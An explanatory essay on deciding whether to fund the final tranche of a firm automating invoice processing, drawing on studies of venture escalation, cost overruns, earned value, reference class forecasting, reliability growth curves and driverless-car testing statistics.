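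The sample is small and contains only acquired companies, so Broughman and Fried checked a random sample of 102 US companies with a wider range of outcomes. Inside rounds made up about 20% of later financings at companies that went public and over 40% at companies that failed or remained unsold.

### Domestic and foreign investors

Researchers can look for irrational persistence by comparing investors who have different ties to the same kind of company. Devigne and colleagues did this with 684 European technology companies, which they followed until 2011. The data cover 3,445 investment decisions by domestic firms, foreign firms investing from abroad, and local branches of foreign firms. They expected domestic investors to find it harder to quit because these investors know the founders better and depend more on their local reputation.

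They looked first at cases in which one investor quit and another continued:

| Investor | How often it continued after another quit | How often the company then ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm | One in four | 50.2% |
| Foreign firm investing from abroad | One in four | 36.1% |
| Local branch of a foreign firm | One in three | 30.0% |

Devigne and colleagues conclude that domestic investors escalate their commitment and foreign ones do not. The table also fits the simpler explanation that foreign firms picked better companies or helped them more, since they continued at least as often as domestic firms. Foreign investors were also more experienced. The median domestic firm had made 4 earlier investments, compared with 17 for a firm investing from abroad and 78 for one with a local branch.

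The more detailed analysis has the same difficulty. With each additional round, the chance of success fell more for domestic investors than for foreign ones, but the change in how often they quit did not differ reliably between the two groups. Domestic investors did not respond to worse prospects by quitting more, which is consistent with escalation, but there is no direct evidence that foreign investors are quicker to stop. The researchers controlled for experience and many other differences, and got similar results when they included only investors who had joined in the first round. They acknowledge that they may not have removed every difference between the companies the two groups chose.

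After the researchers allowed for the number of funding rounds, the amount that a firm had already invested did not reliably predict whether it would quit. Spending and rounds rise together, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated, but the result does not support the idea that larger past spending in itself makes investors persist.

The definition of quitting is another problem. Devigne and colleagues counted an investment as terminated if the company had no new funding round or sale for about five years. A company that finished its product, became profitable and never needed more money would count as a failure.

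### Whether funding follows the news

On average, venture capital investors take new information into account when deciding whether to keep funding a project. Ignoring it could lead them to continue too long. Bergemann, Hege and Peng (2008), in *Venture Capital and Sequential Investments*, examined US investments from 1987 to 2002 and found that funding rises after good news about a project. Funding responds more to what investors learn during development than to what they knew before the start. When the risk of failure is high, investors begin with small amounts and spread the money over more rounds. This behavior matches the forward-looking rule.

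The average may hide worse decisions about companies that are doing badly. In *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler tracked US companies founded between 1989 and 1993. Signs of progress, such as the number of patents, predicted how investors funded the companies that eventually succeeded, but not how they funded the unsuccessful ones. Investors may follow the evidence while it is encouraging and rely on other considerations once it is not. Alternatively, patents may be a worse measure of progress in companies that fail, for instance because their problem is a lack of customers.

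### Viable companies that run out of money

Most of these studies look for investors who keep funding a start-up too long. Parry also looks for investors who stop too early, using data on 11,030 US start-ups that received their first venture funding between 2005 and 2015. Records seldom show the cause of a closure, so Parry builds a model of the venture market, fits it to the timing and size of real funding rounds, and uses it to estimate why start-ups closed.

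In the model, investors pay in stages because a founder may hide that a project has failed. Each time the money runs out, the start-up must find a new investor before it is forced to close. Parry estimates that 40% of the start-ups closed although they were still worth funding. Without the obstacles to funding, the share of start-ups that succeed or find a buyer would rise from 30% to 50%.

The opposite error also occurs in the model. Larger early payments protect a company against a later shortage, but they also let failed projects run longer. At any time, about 12% of the start-ups with money left should already have closed.

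Long projects suffer most from scarce funding because they have to raise money more often. Parry estimates that a viable late-stage company has about a 10% chance of failing to find its next investor. At that rate, a company that has to raise money twice has an 81% chance of succeeding every time, and one that has to raise it five times has a 59% chance. Parry estimates that software and internet companies would make up 53% of venture-backed start-ups if funding were free of these problems, compared with 61% now. Fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors would make up a larger share.

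The 40% estimate depends heavily on the assumption in Parry's model that new investors can recognise projects that have already failed. In the model, every start-up still looking for money is therefore viable, and every closure during the search is premature. If real investors often refuse to fund a start-up because they have noticed a fatal weakness, the true figure is lower. The model also requires a new investor in every round, so it cannot show how many of these companies their existing investors should have rescued.

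### Reading the records for an automation firm

None of these studies looks separately at companies that employ people to do work that software is meant to take over. A database would probably list the invoice firm under software, the field that Parry finds gets too large a share of funding. But if the firm's last invoices take years to automate, its need for repeated funding will be closer to a biotechnology company's. It has also spent $80 million, far more than most companies in the samples. Those that Broughman and Fried studied had raised an average of $44 million.

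The databases record neither the manual share nor the cost to complete. Two companies that each raise $20 million in a fourth round look the same, even if one needs only a better image filter and the other has to rebuild its software. Even the most recent sample, Parry's, includes only companies first funded by 2015, long before an outside AI model could suddenly remove much of the remaining work.

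The records are more useful for interpreting a refusal by outside investors. Suppose the invoice firm's investors put its chance of success at 50%, and every outsider they approach declines to invest. If outsiders turn down 30% of the projects that would succeed and 70% of those that would fail, the chance of success falls to 30%. Paying the $20 million at once would then be a mistake, but paying $5 million for a first stage would still be better than selling the company.

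How far the estimate should fall depends on why the outsiders refused. If they tested the software on difficult invoices and it failed, their refusal is strong evidence against the project. It is much weaker evidence if they have stopped investing in all such companies because the stock market has fallen.

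## What finished projects show about remaining cost

Venture databases leave out the cost to complete, the figure founders most often get wrong. Engineers and government buyers have recorded the initial estimate and final cost of thousands of finished projects, and for some they also measured progress along the way. Investors can use these records to correct a founder's estimate.

### Stuck at 90%

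A project that appears 90% complete can need much more than another tenth of its budget. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a common pattern in which a project reaches about 90% on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. In one case, a semiconductor firm expected to develop a chip in 34 weeks, and at that deadline it appeared to have done 79% of the work. Tests of the first prototype had revealed major problems, tests of a second revealed more, and the firm finished in week 81.

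Software projects can be reported as 90% complete for much of their lives. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, simulated a NASA software project and concluded that this happens because managers both underestimate the work and cannot see progress well enough to measure it. A team that cannot measure its output may report the share of its budget it has spent as its progress. If the budget is $20 million and the job needs $40 million, the team will report 90% after spending $18 million, when it has done less than half the work. The project will then look at least 90% complete for the remaining 55% of its spending.

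Hidden mistakes widen the gap between reported and actual progress. Cooper's *The Rework Cycle* drew on simulation models that his consulting firm had fitted to dozens of development projects. He calls finished work with undetected errors "undiscovered rework". The errors typically went unnoticed for a quarter to three quarters of the planned design time, and by then teams had often built other work on top of them. Under typical conditions, a manager could honestly report that a project was 90% complete when it was only 75 or 80% complete.

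One of Cooper's clients had a thousand people on a project that seemed to make no progress for a year. The team had reported the work as about 70% complete when the real figure was as low as 30%. It completed another 25 to 30% during the year, but also found so many old errors that it still reported about 70% at the end. Cooper concedes that his sample is biased, because managers rarely hire consultants for projects that run smoothly.

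Suppose the invoice firm has to automate 100 kinds of difficult invoice and has marked 90 as done. If a fifth of those have undiscovered faults, only 72 are really done and 28 remain. If a fifth of the new fixes are faulty too, the firm will need about 35 more fixes (28 ÷ 0.8), not 10.

### Three requests for $20 million

An investor who follows the forward-looking rule can still lose money on a series of bad estimates. Suppose the invoice firm's founder says that $20 million will certainly finish the automation. The finished business is worth $46 million, so paying gains $26 million, compared with $5 million from a sale. The investors pay, but the money runs out and the founder asks for another $20 million. The calculation is the same, so they pay again. They pay a third time for the same reason, and the firm finishes the automation. The investors have now spent $60 million on a business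 worth $46 million, which leaves them $19 million worse off than if they had sold at the start.

The investors took this loss because they believed the second and third estimates as readily as the first, not because of the rule. They were right to pay the third $20 million if it would finish the job. But the two missed estimates were evidence about how far to trust the third, even though the $40 million already spent was sunk.

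How much the investors should lower their confidence depends on how much founders differ in forecasting ability. Suppose half of all founders forecast well and finish within the amount they request 80% of the time, while the other half finish within it only 20% of the time. At first, the investors cannot tell which kind of founder they have.

| Request | Chance that this founder forecasts well | Chance that $20 million is enough |
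|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 20% | 32% |
| Third | 6% | 24% |

The earlier thresholds were about 49% for paying the whole amount at once and 34% for a $5 million trial that is right 80% of the time. So the investors should pay the first time and refuse the second time, unless they can run a more accurate trial.

The reason for a miss also matters. If a supplier withdrew the AI model that the firm's software ran on, the delay is weak evidence about the founder's forecasting. If the difficult invoices took longer than expected, the investors should assume that the rest will too.

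### The estimate at completion

Defence contractors use a method called *earned value* to update a cost estimate from a project's own record. It needs three figures:

- the budget for the whole job (B)
- the actual cost so far (A)
- the earned value (E), which is the amount the budget allowed for the work that is now finished.

The ratio E/A, known as the cost performance index, is the value of work earned per dollar spent. The estimate at completion assumes that the remaining work will cost as much, relative to its budget, as the finished work did:

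estimate at completion = A + (B − E) ÷ (E/A)

Suppose the invoice firm has spent $10 million of its $20 million tranche and finished work it had budgeted at $8 million. The index is 0.8. At that rate, the remaining $12 million of budgeted work will cost $15 million, for a total of $25 million.

To keep the total to $21 million, the firm would have to do the remaining $12 million of work for $11 million, after overspending on everything so far. A founder might expect this because the slow start is over, but such recoveries are rare. Christensen reports in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* that a US Defense Department office reviewed more than 500 contracts and found that a contract that was over budget when 15% complete was highly unlikely to recover.

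Early research suggested that the index settles quickly. In a sample of Air Force contracts, Christensen and Payne found that it moved by no more than 10% after a contract was 20% complete. Christensen and Heise then found that the index stayed within a range of less than 0.20 from that point on in 155 defence contracts. Petter, Ritschel and White describe this as a rule of thumb in the field, the "stability rule". Even so, a fall within that range, from 0.8 to 0.65, would raise the invoice firm's estimated total from $25 million to about $31 million.

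An estimate of the final cost takes longer to become reliable. In Christensen's 1996 study, estimates based on the index came within 10% of the final cost once contracts were about half complete, or 60% complete for development contracts. A 2019 study by Kim and colleagues put the point at about 55% completion. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion*, which covers long development programmes, puts it at about 70%.

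These percentages use the final budget, which nobody knows while the work is under way. A firm that has earned $18 million against a $20 million budget would calculate that its project is 90% complete. If the firm later discovers more work and the budget grows to $30 million, the project was only 60% complete at that point, and the firm's estimate was not yet reliable by the stricter standard.

The estimate at completion is better read as a minimum. Christensen and Heise report that a defence official criticised the managers of the A-12, a naval attack aircraft, for treating the estimate as the most the programme could cost. After the government cancelled the A-12, programme offices had to justify any forecast below the index-based figure.

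Investors in automation have particular reason for caution because the cases left until last tend to be the hardest. Suppose that in the series of three requests, the first $20 million completes half of the work in the original budget and the second completes another sixth. The formula gives a remaining cost of $20 million each time, so it would have supported both later requests. But at the pace of the second $20 million alone, the last third of the work would cost $40 million. Investors should therefore ask for the ratio over the most recent months as well as the average since the start.

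### Forecasting from similar projects

A project's own record is too short to be much use early on, and it cannot reveal problems that have yet to appear. *Reference class forecasting* uses the results of other projects instead. It applies the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's idea that planners who study the details of their own plan tend to be too optimistic, and should look at what happened to similar plans. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, set out the practical method. For a request like the invoice firm's, it would work as follows:

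1. Choose a set of similar finished projects, the reference class.
2. For each one, divide the actual cost by the estimated cost, and list the results from lowest to highest.
3. Decide where in this distribution the new project is likely to fall.
4. Adjust the estimate to match the risk of an overrun that the investors will accept.

In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report that railway planners had to add 40% to a cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%. For a project type with the same record of overruns, a $20 million request would become $28 million or $33.6 million, respectively.

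Computing projects have a less regular record. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, and compares actual cost with the estimate for 4,677 of them. The median project cost almost exactly its estimate, and underruns were about as common as overruns. Yet the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a few cost vastly more. The worst overrun was on a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, or about 280 times as much. That one job adds 0.06 to the average ratio.

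Above twice the estimate, the data fit a *power law*, a distribution in which extreme results are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. In this part of the data, called the tail, the share of projects whose cost exceeds *x* times the estimate is about

(x/2)^−1.3

About 41% of the projects in the tail therefore cost more than four times their estimate, and 12% cost more than ten times. The median in the tail is 3.4 times the estimate, but the theoretical average is 8.7 times. Even this formula understates the most extreme overruns. For part of the tail, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a curve so flat that it has no finite average, so a sample's average tends to keep rising as the sample grows and includes larger overruns.

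The size of the tail is less clear. The paper counts 495 of the 4,677 projects (11%) in it, but also describes them as 26.5% of the observations. The second figure may refer only to projects that went over budget. The difference matters to the invoice firm because finishing is worth more than selling as long as the cost to complete is below $41 million, about twice the request. The chance of exceeding that limit is about 10% using the first figure, or about 26% using the second.

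Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail comes from connections between the parts of a system, since one faulty part can force changes in many others. Their simulation of a system of 300 parts produced a similar tail, but they gave two of the parts a very large number of connections and allowed the first fault to be enormous. The simulation shows only that the explanation is possible. At the invoice firm, for example, a new image filter could disrupt the software that finds totals, tax numbers and dates.

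### Why the average misleads

An invented reference class with nearly the same median and average as the real data shows how this affects a decision. The gain is the $46 million value of the finished business minus the cost to complete.

| Actual cost ÷ estimate | Share of projects | Cost to complete | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | $20 million | $26 million |
| 1.5 | 20% | $30 million | $16 million |
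| 2.5 | 15% | $50 million | −$4 million |
| 6 | 10% | $120 million | −$74 million |

The average cost is $36.5 million. Investors who had to finish whatever happened would gain $9.5 million on average, which is better than selling. If the worst tenth of projects cost 20 times their estimate instead of six, the average cost would rise to $64.5 million and these investors would lose $18.5 million on average, although the other 90% of projects are unchanged. With only a few dozen projects to study, investors could easily get either average by chance.

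Investors who can stop funding a project don't have to rely on the average. If they give up on any project still unfinished after they have spent $50 million, and sell the company for $5 million, they gain $12.4 million on average in both cases. The cost of finishing the worst projects doesn't affect them because they never finish those projects.

A range with probabilities is therefore more useful than a single corrected figure. In this example, $20 million has a 55% chance of being enough, $30 million a 75% chance and $50 million a 90% chance. Above $50 million, the investors need to know only that there is a one-in-ten chance of a much higher cost, and that they should plan to stop before reaching it.

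### What the critics dispute

Researchers mainly disagree about why costs overrun. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues blamed optimism and deliberate misrepresentation for underestimates in transport projects. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attack that work's methods and conclusions. Forster (2018) reports in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* that they found no evidence that delusion or deception was the main cause. Love and other critics give more weight to complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error. They also argue that estimators can be too pessimistic and that teams may correct individuals' biases.

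The computing data give the critics some support. If optimism affected most estimates, the median project should have gone over budget, and it did not. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects, which may have had the most optimistic estimates.

Investors can correct an estimate without settling this dispute, since the distribution of past overruns is the same whatever caused them. The cause matters more when they decide what to do next. If the founder of the invoice firm asked for too little on purpose, the investors may want a different founder. If nobody could have known how many scans were illegible, a trial would help more than a new founder.

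Other criticisms concern the method itself. Founders who expect investors to add 40% can lower their estimates first. Investors may also count the same risk twice by adding the correction to a figure that already contains a safety margin, or to an estimate at completion that already reflects the project's overspending. Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, questioned whether raw figures from past projects are a sound basis for new estimates. One reason for doubt is that they include the cost of past mistakes, which a better-run project might avoid.

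Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers and found that reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from those of similar finished projects, generally improves forecasts, with exceptions. In a study of 23 construction projects, it was more accurate than earned value. In an earlier test on a single construction project, it did better only when the reference projects were similar enough to the new one. For public buildings in Turkey, it worked best before the design stage, and statistical methods based on detailed estimates did better afterwards. The final round of funding comes late in a project, so investors should give more weight to the firm's own record than they would at the start.

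### Failure rates for AI projects

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of organisations had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. As Wiblin (2026) points out, this means a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The findings draw on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of public AI projects. The report describes them as a 95% failure rate, which is now the best-known figure for AI projects, but most of that 95% had never run a pilot.

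A pilot counted as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so breaking even was not enough. Wiblin calculates that if the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents only two or three companies. He adds that the people behind the report were developing or selling the kind of AI tool it recommends, and that the pilots used 2024 models, which were far weaker than later ones.

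Another widely quoted figure is that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) takes this figure from a survey of 1,006 people in October and November 2024. On average, respondents said their organisation abandoned 46% of its AI projects between proof of concept (an early test of whether an idea works) and production. Both figures depend on what respondents knew or remembered, and they count a two-week test the same as a project that cost millions.

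A newer survey by S&P Global (2026) found that companies had terminated 26% of their AI initiatives on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 46% abandonment rate because it covers initiatives at any stage. For energy companies, it also covers only initiatives begun in the past 12 months, many of which had not had time to fail. These companies had terminated 34%, including 9% that they shut down after deployment, and had successfully deployed another 37%. The remaining 29% were presumably still in progress.

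Another survey, Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), covered more than 3,200 business and technology leaders and found that only 25% worked at organisations that had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. Many of the experiments that had not reached production may also still be running.

None of these surveys compares what a project cost with what its managers had estimated, and some companies could not make that comparison. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at large and medium-sized organisations and found that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what the respondent's department had spent on AI in 2025. The surveys show that companies drop many AI projects early, which is often sensible, but the surveys are poor evidence about a firm that has automated 70% of its work and wants money for the rest.

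### Choosing the reference class

The ideal class for the invoice firm would be other companies that automated most of a service and then estimated the cost of finishing. Few such companies exist, and most keep their figures private, so investors must choose between a large class of less similar projects and a small class of more similar ones. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same problem for fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built. In that case, researchers recommend using other projects that were equally new and complex.

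Computing projects are the largest class available, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured overruns against the final business case, which was set before work began. A founder who asks for a final tranche is estimating only the remaining work. That estimate could be more accurate, because the firm has learned a great deal, or less accurate, because only the hardest work is left. It is therefore most useful to compare the estimated and actual costs of finishing other projects from a similar point.

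Older projects may still be relevant even though a new AI model can suddenly remove much of the work. Computing changed a great deal over the 13 years of the data, but the size of overruns did not change significantly. This may be because managers with better tools also promise more.

Unfinished projects are easy to leave out of a reference class, which makes the class look too favourable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 companies for data, and only 29 agreed. The researchers believe the companies that refused probably had worse results, and that including terminated projects would also have made the figures worse.

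Suppose the investors find ten firms that once asked for money to finish automating a service. Six finished, at one to two times their estimates. The other four closed before finishing, after spending three times theirs. If the investors look only at the six that finished, they will miss that at least 40% of the ten would have needed more than three times their estimates. They should count the amount each unfinished project spent as a minimum, even if the firm closed for an unrelated reason, such as a general shortage of funding, because finishing would have cost at least that much.

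The firm's own past estimates are another small class, and the easiest to obtain. The invoice firm first estimated a cost of $20 million. By the time of its third $20 million request, it has spent $40 million and says it needs $20 million more, so the true cost is at least three times the first estimate. By the same reasoning, the remaining cost at the time of the second estimate was at least twice that estimate. Multiplying the third request by these ratios gives $40 million to $60 million. Only the bottom of that range is below the $41 million at which selling becomes the better choice.

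Large corrections can also stop good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have prevented some losses but also rejected some dams worth building, and overall it did not improve the economic results. If the investors in the invoice firm doubled or tripled every founder's estimate, they would avoid most bad final tranches but also reject some good ones. When the corrected range includes the $41 million limit, they would do better to pay for a small trial on the hardest invoices than to approve or refuse the whole request.

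## Measuring how much automation remains

The firm's own performance data are more direct evidence of the remaining cost than records of other projects, because they show which cases still need a person and how fast the number of those cases is falling. But a firm that has automated 70% of its cases may have done much less than 70% of the work, since the last cases usually cost far more to automate than the first.

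### Why the last cases cost the most

Engineers make a machine more reliable by running it until it fails, then finding and removing the cause. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper by Jones, explains why this process has diminishing returns. Common faults tend to appear early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find.

At the invoice firm, a fault that affects one invoice in a thousand turns up 10,000 times a year, but one that affects one in a million turns up only ten times, and those ten invoices may look like unrelated accidents. Rare invoices also differ from each other, so software that learns to read a handwritten total is no better at handling an invoice in two currencies.

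Each fix therefore saves less than the one before. Suppose a fix costs $5,000 in engineering time. If a layout appears on 1% of invoices, entering those invoices by hand costs the firm $400,000 a year in labour, so the fix pays for itself in less than a week. If a layout appears 100 times a year, entering those invoices by hand costs $400 a year, and the fix would take more than 12 years to pay for itself. The firm should keep paying a person to handle those invoices.

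Cutting the manual share from 5% to the firm's target of 2% would save $1.2 million a year, or $6 million over five years. If that cut accounts for more than $6 million of the $20 million request, the firm should stop at 5%.

Engineers can also create rare cases instead of waiting for them. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless taxi company Waymo writes that finding every unusual event on the road is impossible, so its engineers simulate some of the rarest. The invoice firm could similarly blur or rotate good scans, but this covers only the problems its engineers have thought of.

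### Duane's curve

In 1962 the engineer J. T. Duane published failure data for several systems under development. SaRS, a British engineering society, lists hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine among them. When Duane plotted the average time between failures against total operating time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell on a straight line, as ReliaSoft's *Duane Model* recounts. This means that the failure rate falls as a power of experience:

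failure rate = α · t^(−β)

Here *t* is the total operating time so far, α sets the level of the curve and β is the growth exponent. *Power law (Duane) model*, in the engineering handbook of the US standards agency NIST, gives a typical range for β of 0.3 to 0.6 in industrial tests.

To apply the model to the invoice firm, count each invoice that needs a person as a failure, and measure experience by the number of invoices processed. To cut the manual share from m₁ to m₂, the firm must multiply its experience by

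(m₁/m₂)^(1/β)

With an exponent of 0.5, going from 100% to 30% takes about 11 times the starting experience, and going from 30% to 2% takes 225 times the experience accumulated by then. If the firm has processed 40 million invoices so far, it would have to reach a total of 9 billion, which would take nearly 900 years at its present volume.

| Growth exponent | Experience multiplies by, from 100% to 30% | Experience multiplies by, from 30% to 2% |
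|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 | 8,300 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 870 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 225 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 91 |

Measuring experience by money spent also gives a discouraging estimate. The final $20 million would add a quarter to the $80 million already spent. With an exponent of 0.5, that would cut the manual share only to about 27%.

These figures are not forecasts, because Duane's model describes equipment whose faults appear as it runs, while the firm can assign its engineers directly to the hard invoices. But if the firm's past progress has followed such a curve, a founder who promises to reach 2% for $20 million is predicting a sharp break from it, and the investors should ask what will cause it.

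### Fitting the curve to real data

The answer depends heavily on the exponent, which a few measurements cannot determine. Suppose the manual share fell from 40% to 30% while the firm's experience doubled. The exponent would then be about 0.42, and reaching 2% would take about 680 times the present experience. That multiple falls to about 260 if the first measurement should have been 42%, and rises to about 2,800 if it should have been 38%.

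Ten failures are also too few for a precise estimate. In a NIST example, a 1,500-hour test with ten failures gives an exponent of 0.52 and an average of 310 hours between failures by the end. Even if the model is correct, the 80% confidence interval for that average is 158 to 549 hours.

The curve may also flatten. Jones examined 14 sets of failure data from engineering handbooks and a research paper, and four showed no improvement. In the other ten, the final failure rate averaged 17% of the initial one. Jones argues that failures typically settle at a constant rate after a short period of rapid improvement. A curve that levels off at a manual share of 17% can pass through the same two points, 100% and 30%, as the curve with an exponent of 0.5, but the firm would then never reach 2%, however much it spent.

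More data helps, but models can still produce different forecasts. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied several growth models, including Duane's, to 528 Waymo "disengagements", failures in which control passed from the car to its human test driver. Most of the models' forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model's forecasts for its past errors removed much of the bias. Investors could ask the invoice firm for its old forecasts of the manual share and correct its new ones in the same way.

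Failure counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much work was done. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, compared disengagements at four companies testing cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was seven times as high.

Pan and colleagues also looked for improvement over time. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, but the monthly figures were so irregular that they could not distinguish this from no change. They concluded that it was better to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress. Waymo later drove hundreds of millions of miles without anyone at the wheel, so two years of nearly flat figures did not mean that its project was failing.

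### How much testing a claim needs

If a founder offers a run of *n* independent cases without a failure as proof that the software works, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If each case fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

For rare failures, the rule requires an enormous amount of testing. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on about 96 deaths.

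Waymo has since reached the first of these distances. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that it adds about 50 million a quarter, so it would have passed 275 million in July. But the test also requires that there be no deaths, and Waymo still considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of deaths.

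Rates of more common events can be measured much sooner. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Other evidence can change how much testing is necessary. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the 275 million miles for people with different prior beliefs. Someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles without a death, while someone 10% confident would need 476 million. A founder's confidence can therefore shorten a test only if the founder has good grounds for it, such as earlier tests on similar documents.

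Invoices are far cheaper to test than cars. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of its automated invoices contains an error, the firm has to check about 3,000 and find no errors. At $4 per invoice, the test costs $12,000. A single error among the 3,000 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. The firm would then have to check about 1,700 more invoices without finding another error to support its original claim.

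The test cases must be independent and typical of the work the firm will do. Three thousand invoices from three suppliers may provide little more evidence than three tests. The result also applies only to the version of the software the firm tested. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions or the surrounding tools change.

### What investors should inspect

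The overall manual share hides too much to be the only measure of progress. Investors should first ask for it by type of invoice, together with the number of each type. Suppose the invoice firm has two groups of customers:

| Customers | Invoices per year | Handled by people | Manual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 million | 1.2 million | 15% |
| Difficult | 2 million | 1.8 million | 90% |
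| All | 10 million | 3 million | 30% |

If the firm drops the difficult customers, its manual share falls from 30% to 15% without any change in the software. This would meet the 15% target that the investors might have set for the next payment. It would also cut the annual loss from $2 million to $0.8 million, so it may be a sound business decision.

With 8 million invoices and a manual share of 2%, the finished firm would earn about $3.4 million a year, or $17 million over five years, instead of $46 million. Spending $20 million on the final tranche would then lose money even if success were certain. Finishing would beat a $5 million sale only if the remaining work cost less than about $12 million.

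The average manual share can fall even if the software gets worse. If the manual share rises to 17% for ordinary customers and 92% for difficult ones, but difficult customers' invoices shrink from 20% to 5% of the total, the overall share falls to about 21%. Investors can correct for this by applying the new manual shares to the original mix of customers, which gives 32%. Waymo does something similar when it compares its cars with human drivers, giving more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most.

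Investors also need to know how many minutes of human work each case takes. Suppose half of the firm's 3 million manual invoices take two minutes each and the other half take ten. If the firm automates all the short ones, its manual share falls by half, but the hours of work fall by only a sixth. Its annual payroll for this work would fall from $12 million to $10 million, not to $6 million.

Unrecorded corrections are harder to find. An employee may fix a wrong date during a quality check without marking the invoice as manual, or the customer may fix it after delivery. The investors should take a random sample of the invoices that the firm counts as fully automated, compare the results with the original documents and check the edit history. In other industries too, whether work counts as automated when people occasionally help depends on the definition. Waymo's driverless miles, for example,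 include trips on which the car requests information from a remote worker.

A firm can also reduce its manual share by letting the software accept less certain readings. People then check fewer invoices, but more errors reach customers. Disengagement rates can mislead in a similar way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a car starts some disengagements itself, when it detects a fault or a dangerous situation, and argues that the rate does not measure safety. A car that misses more of its own faults could have a better rate. Zhao and colleagues add that treating the rate as a safety measure encourages companies to improve the rate instead of safety. The investors should therefore set a limit on errors alongside any target for the manual share.

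Results on new customers show whether the software can handle unfamiliar invoices or has only learned the layouts of existing customers. The investors could compare the share of invoices handled manually in each customer's first three months. If it was 60% for customers who joined two years ago and is still 60% for those who joined this year, the firm has to repeat much of the work for each new customer. Any fall in the overall average would then come from customers who have stayed longer.

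The last figure to check is the cost per case, counting all staff, including contractors, checkers and engineers who write rules for a single customer. The invoice firm spends $32 million a year on 10 million invoices, or $3.20 each. If its manual share falls but the cost per invoice stays at $3.20, other spending has offset the savings, perhaps spending on people with new job titles.

### When a new model breaks the curve

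Duane's curve assumes steady improvement to the same system, but a firm that replaces its software with a new general-purpose AI model may handle many of the remaining cases at once, including some its engineers have never studied. Waymo reports that the driverless car industry once used separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, but now prefers fewer, larger models because the separate modules became impossible to maintain at scale.

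Recent models have become more reliable as well as more capable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. They measured how often a model was right on a single try and how often it would give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each variant in a group.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
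|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models had a single-try accuracy of 96% to 98% but averaged 86% on consistent accuracy, a stricter measure. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy rose by one percentage point and consistent accuracy by nine.

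Small gains in accuracy matter just as much for invoices, because software has to read every field correctly. Suppose an invoice has 20 fields, with independent errors. If the software reads each field correctly 98.2% of the time, about 30% of invoices contain an error. At 99.9%, only 2% do. A gain of less than two percentage points per field could therefore accomplish everything the final tranche is meant to fund, provided the software can also flag the invoices it misreads.

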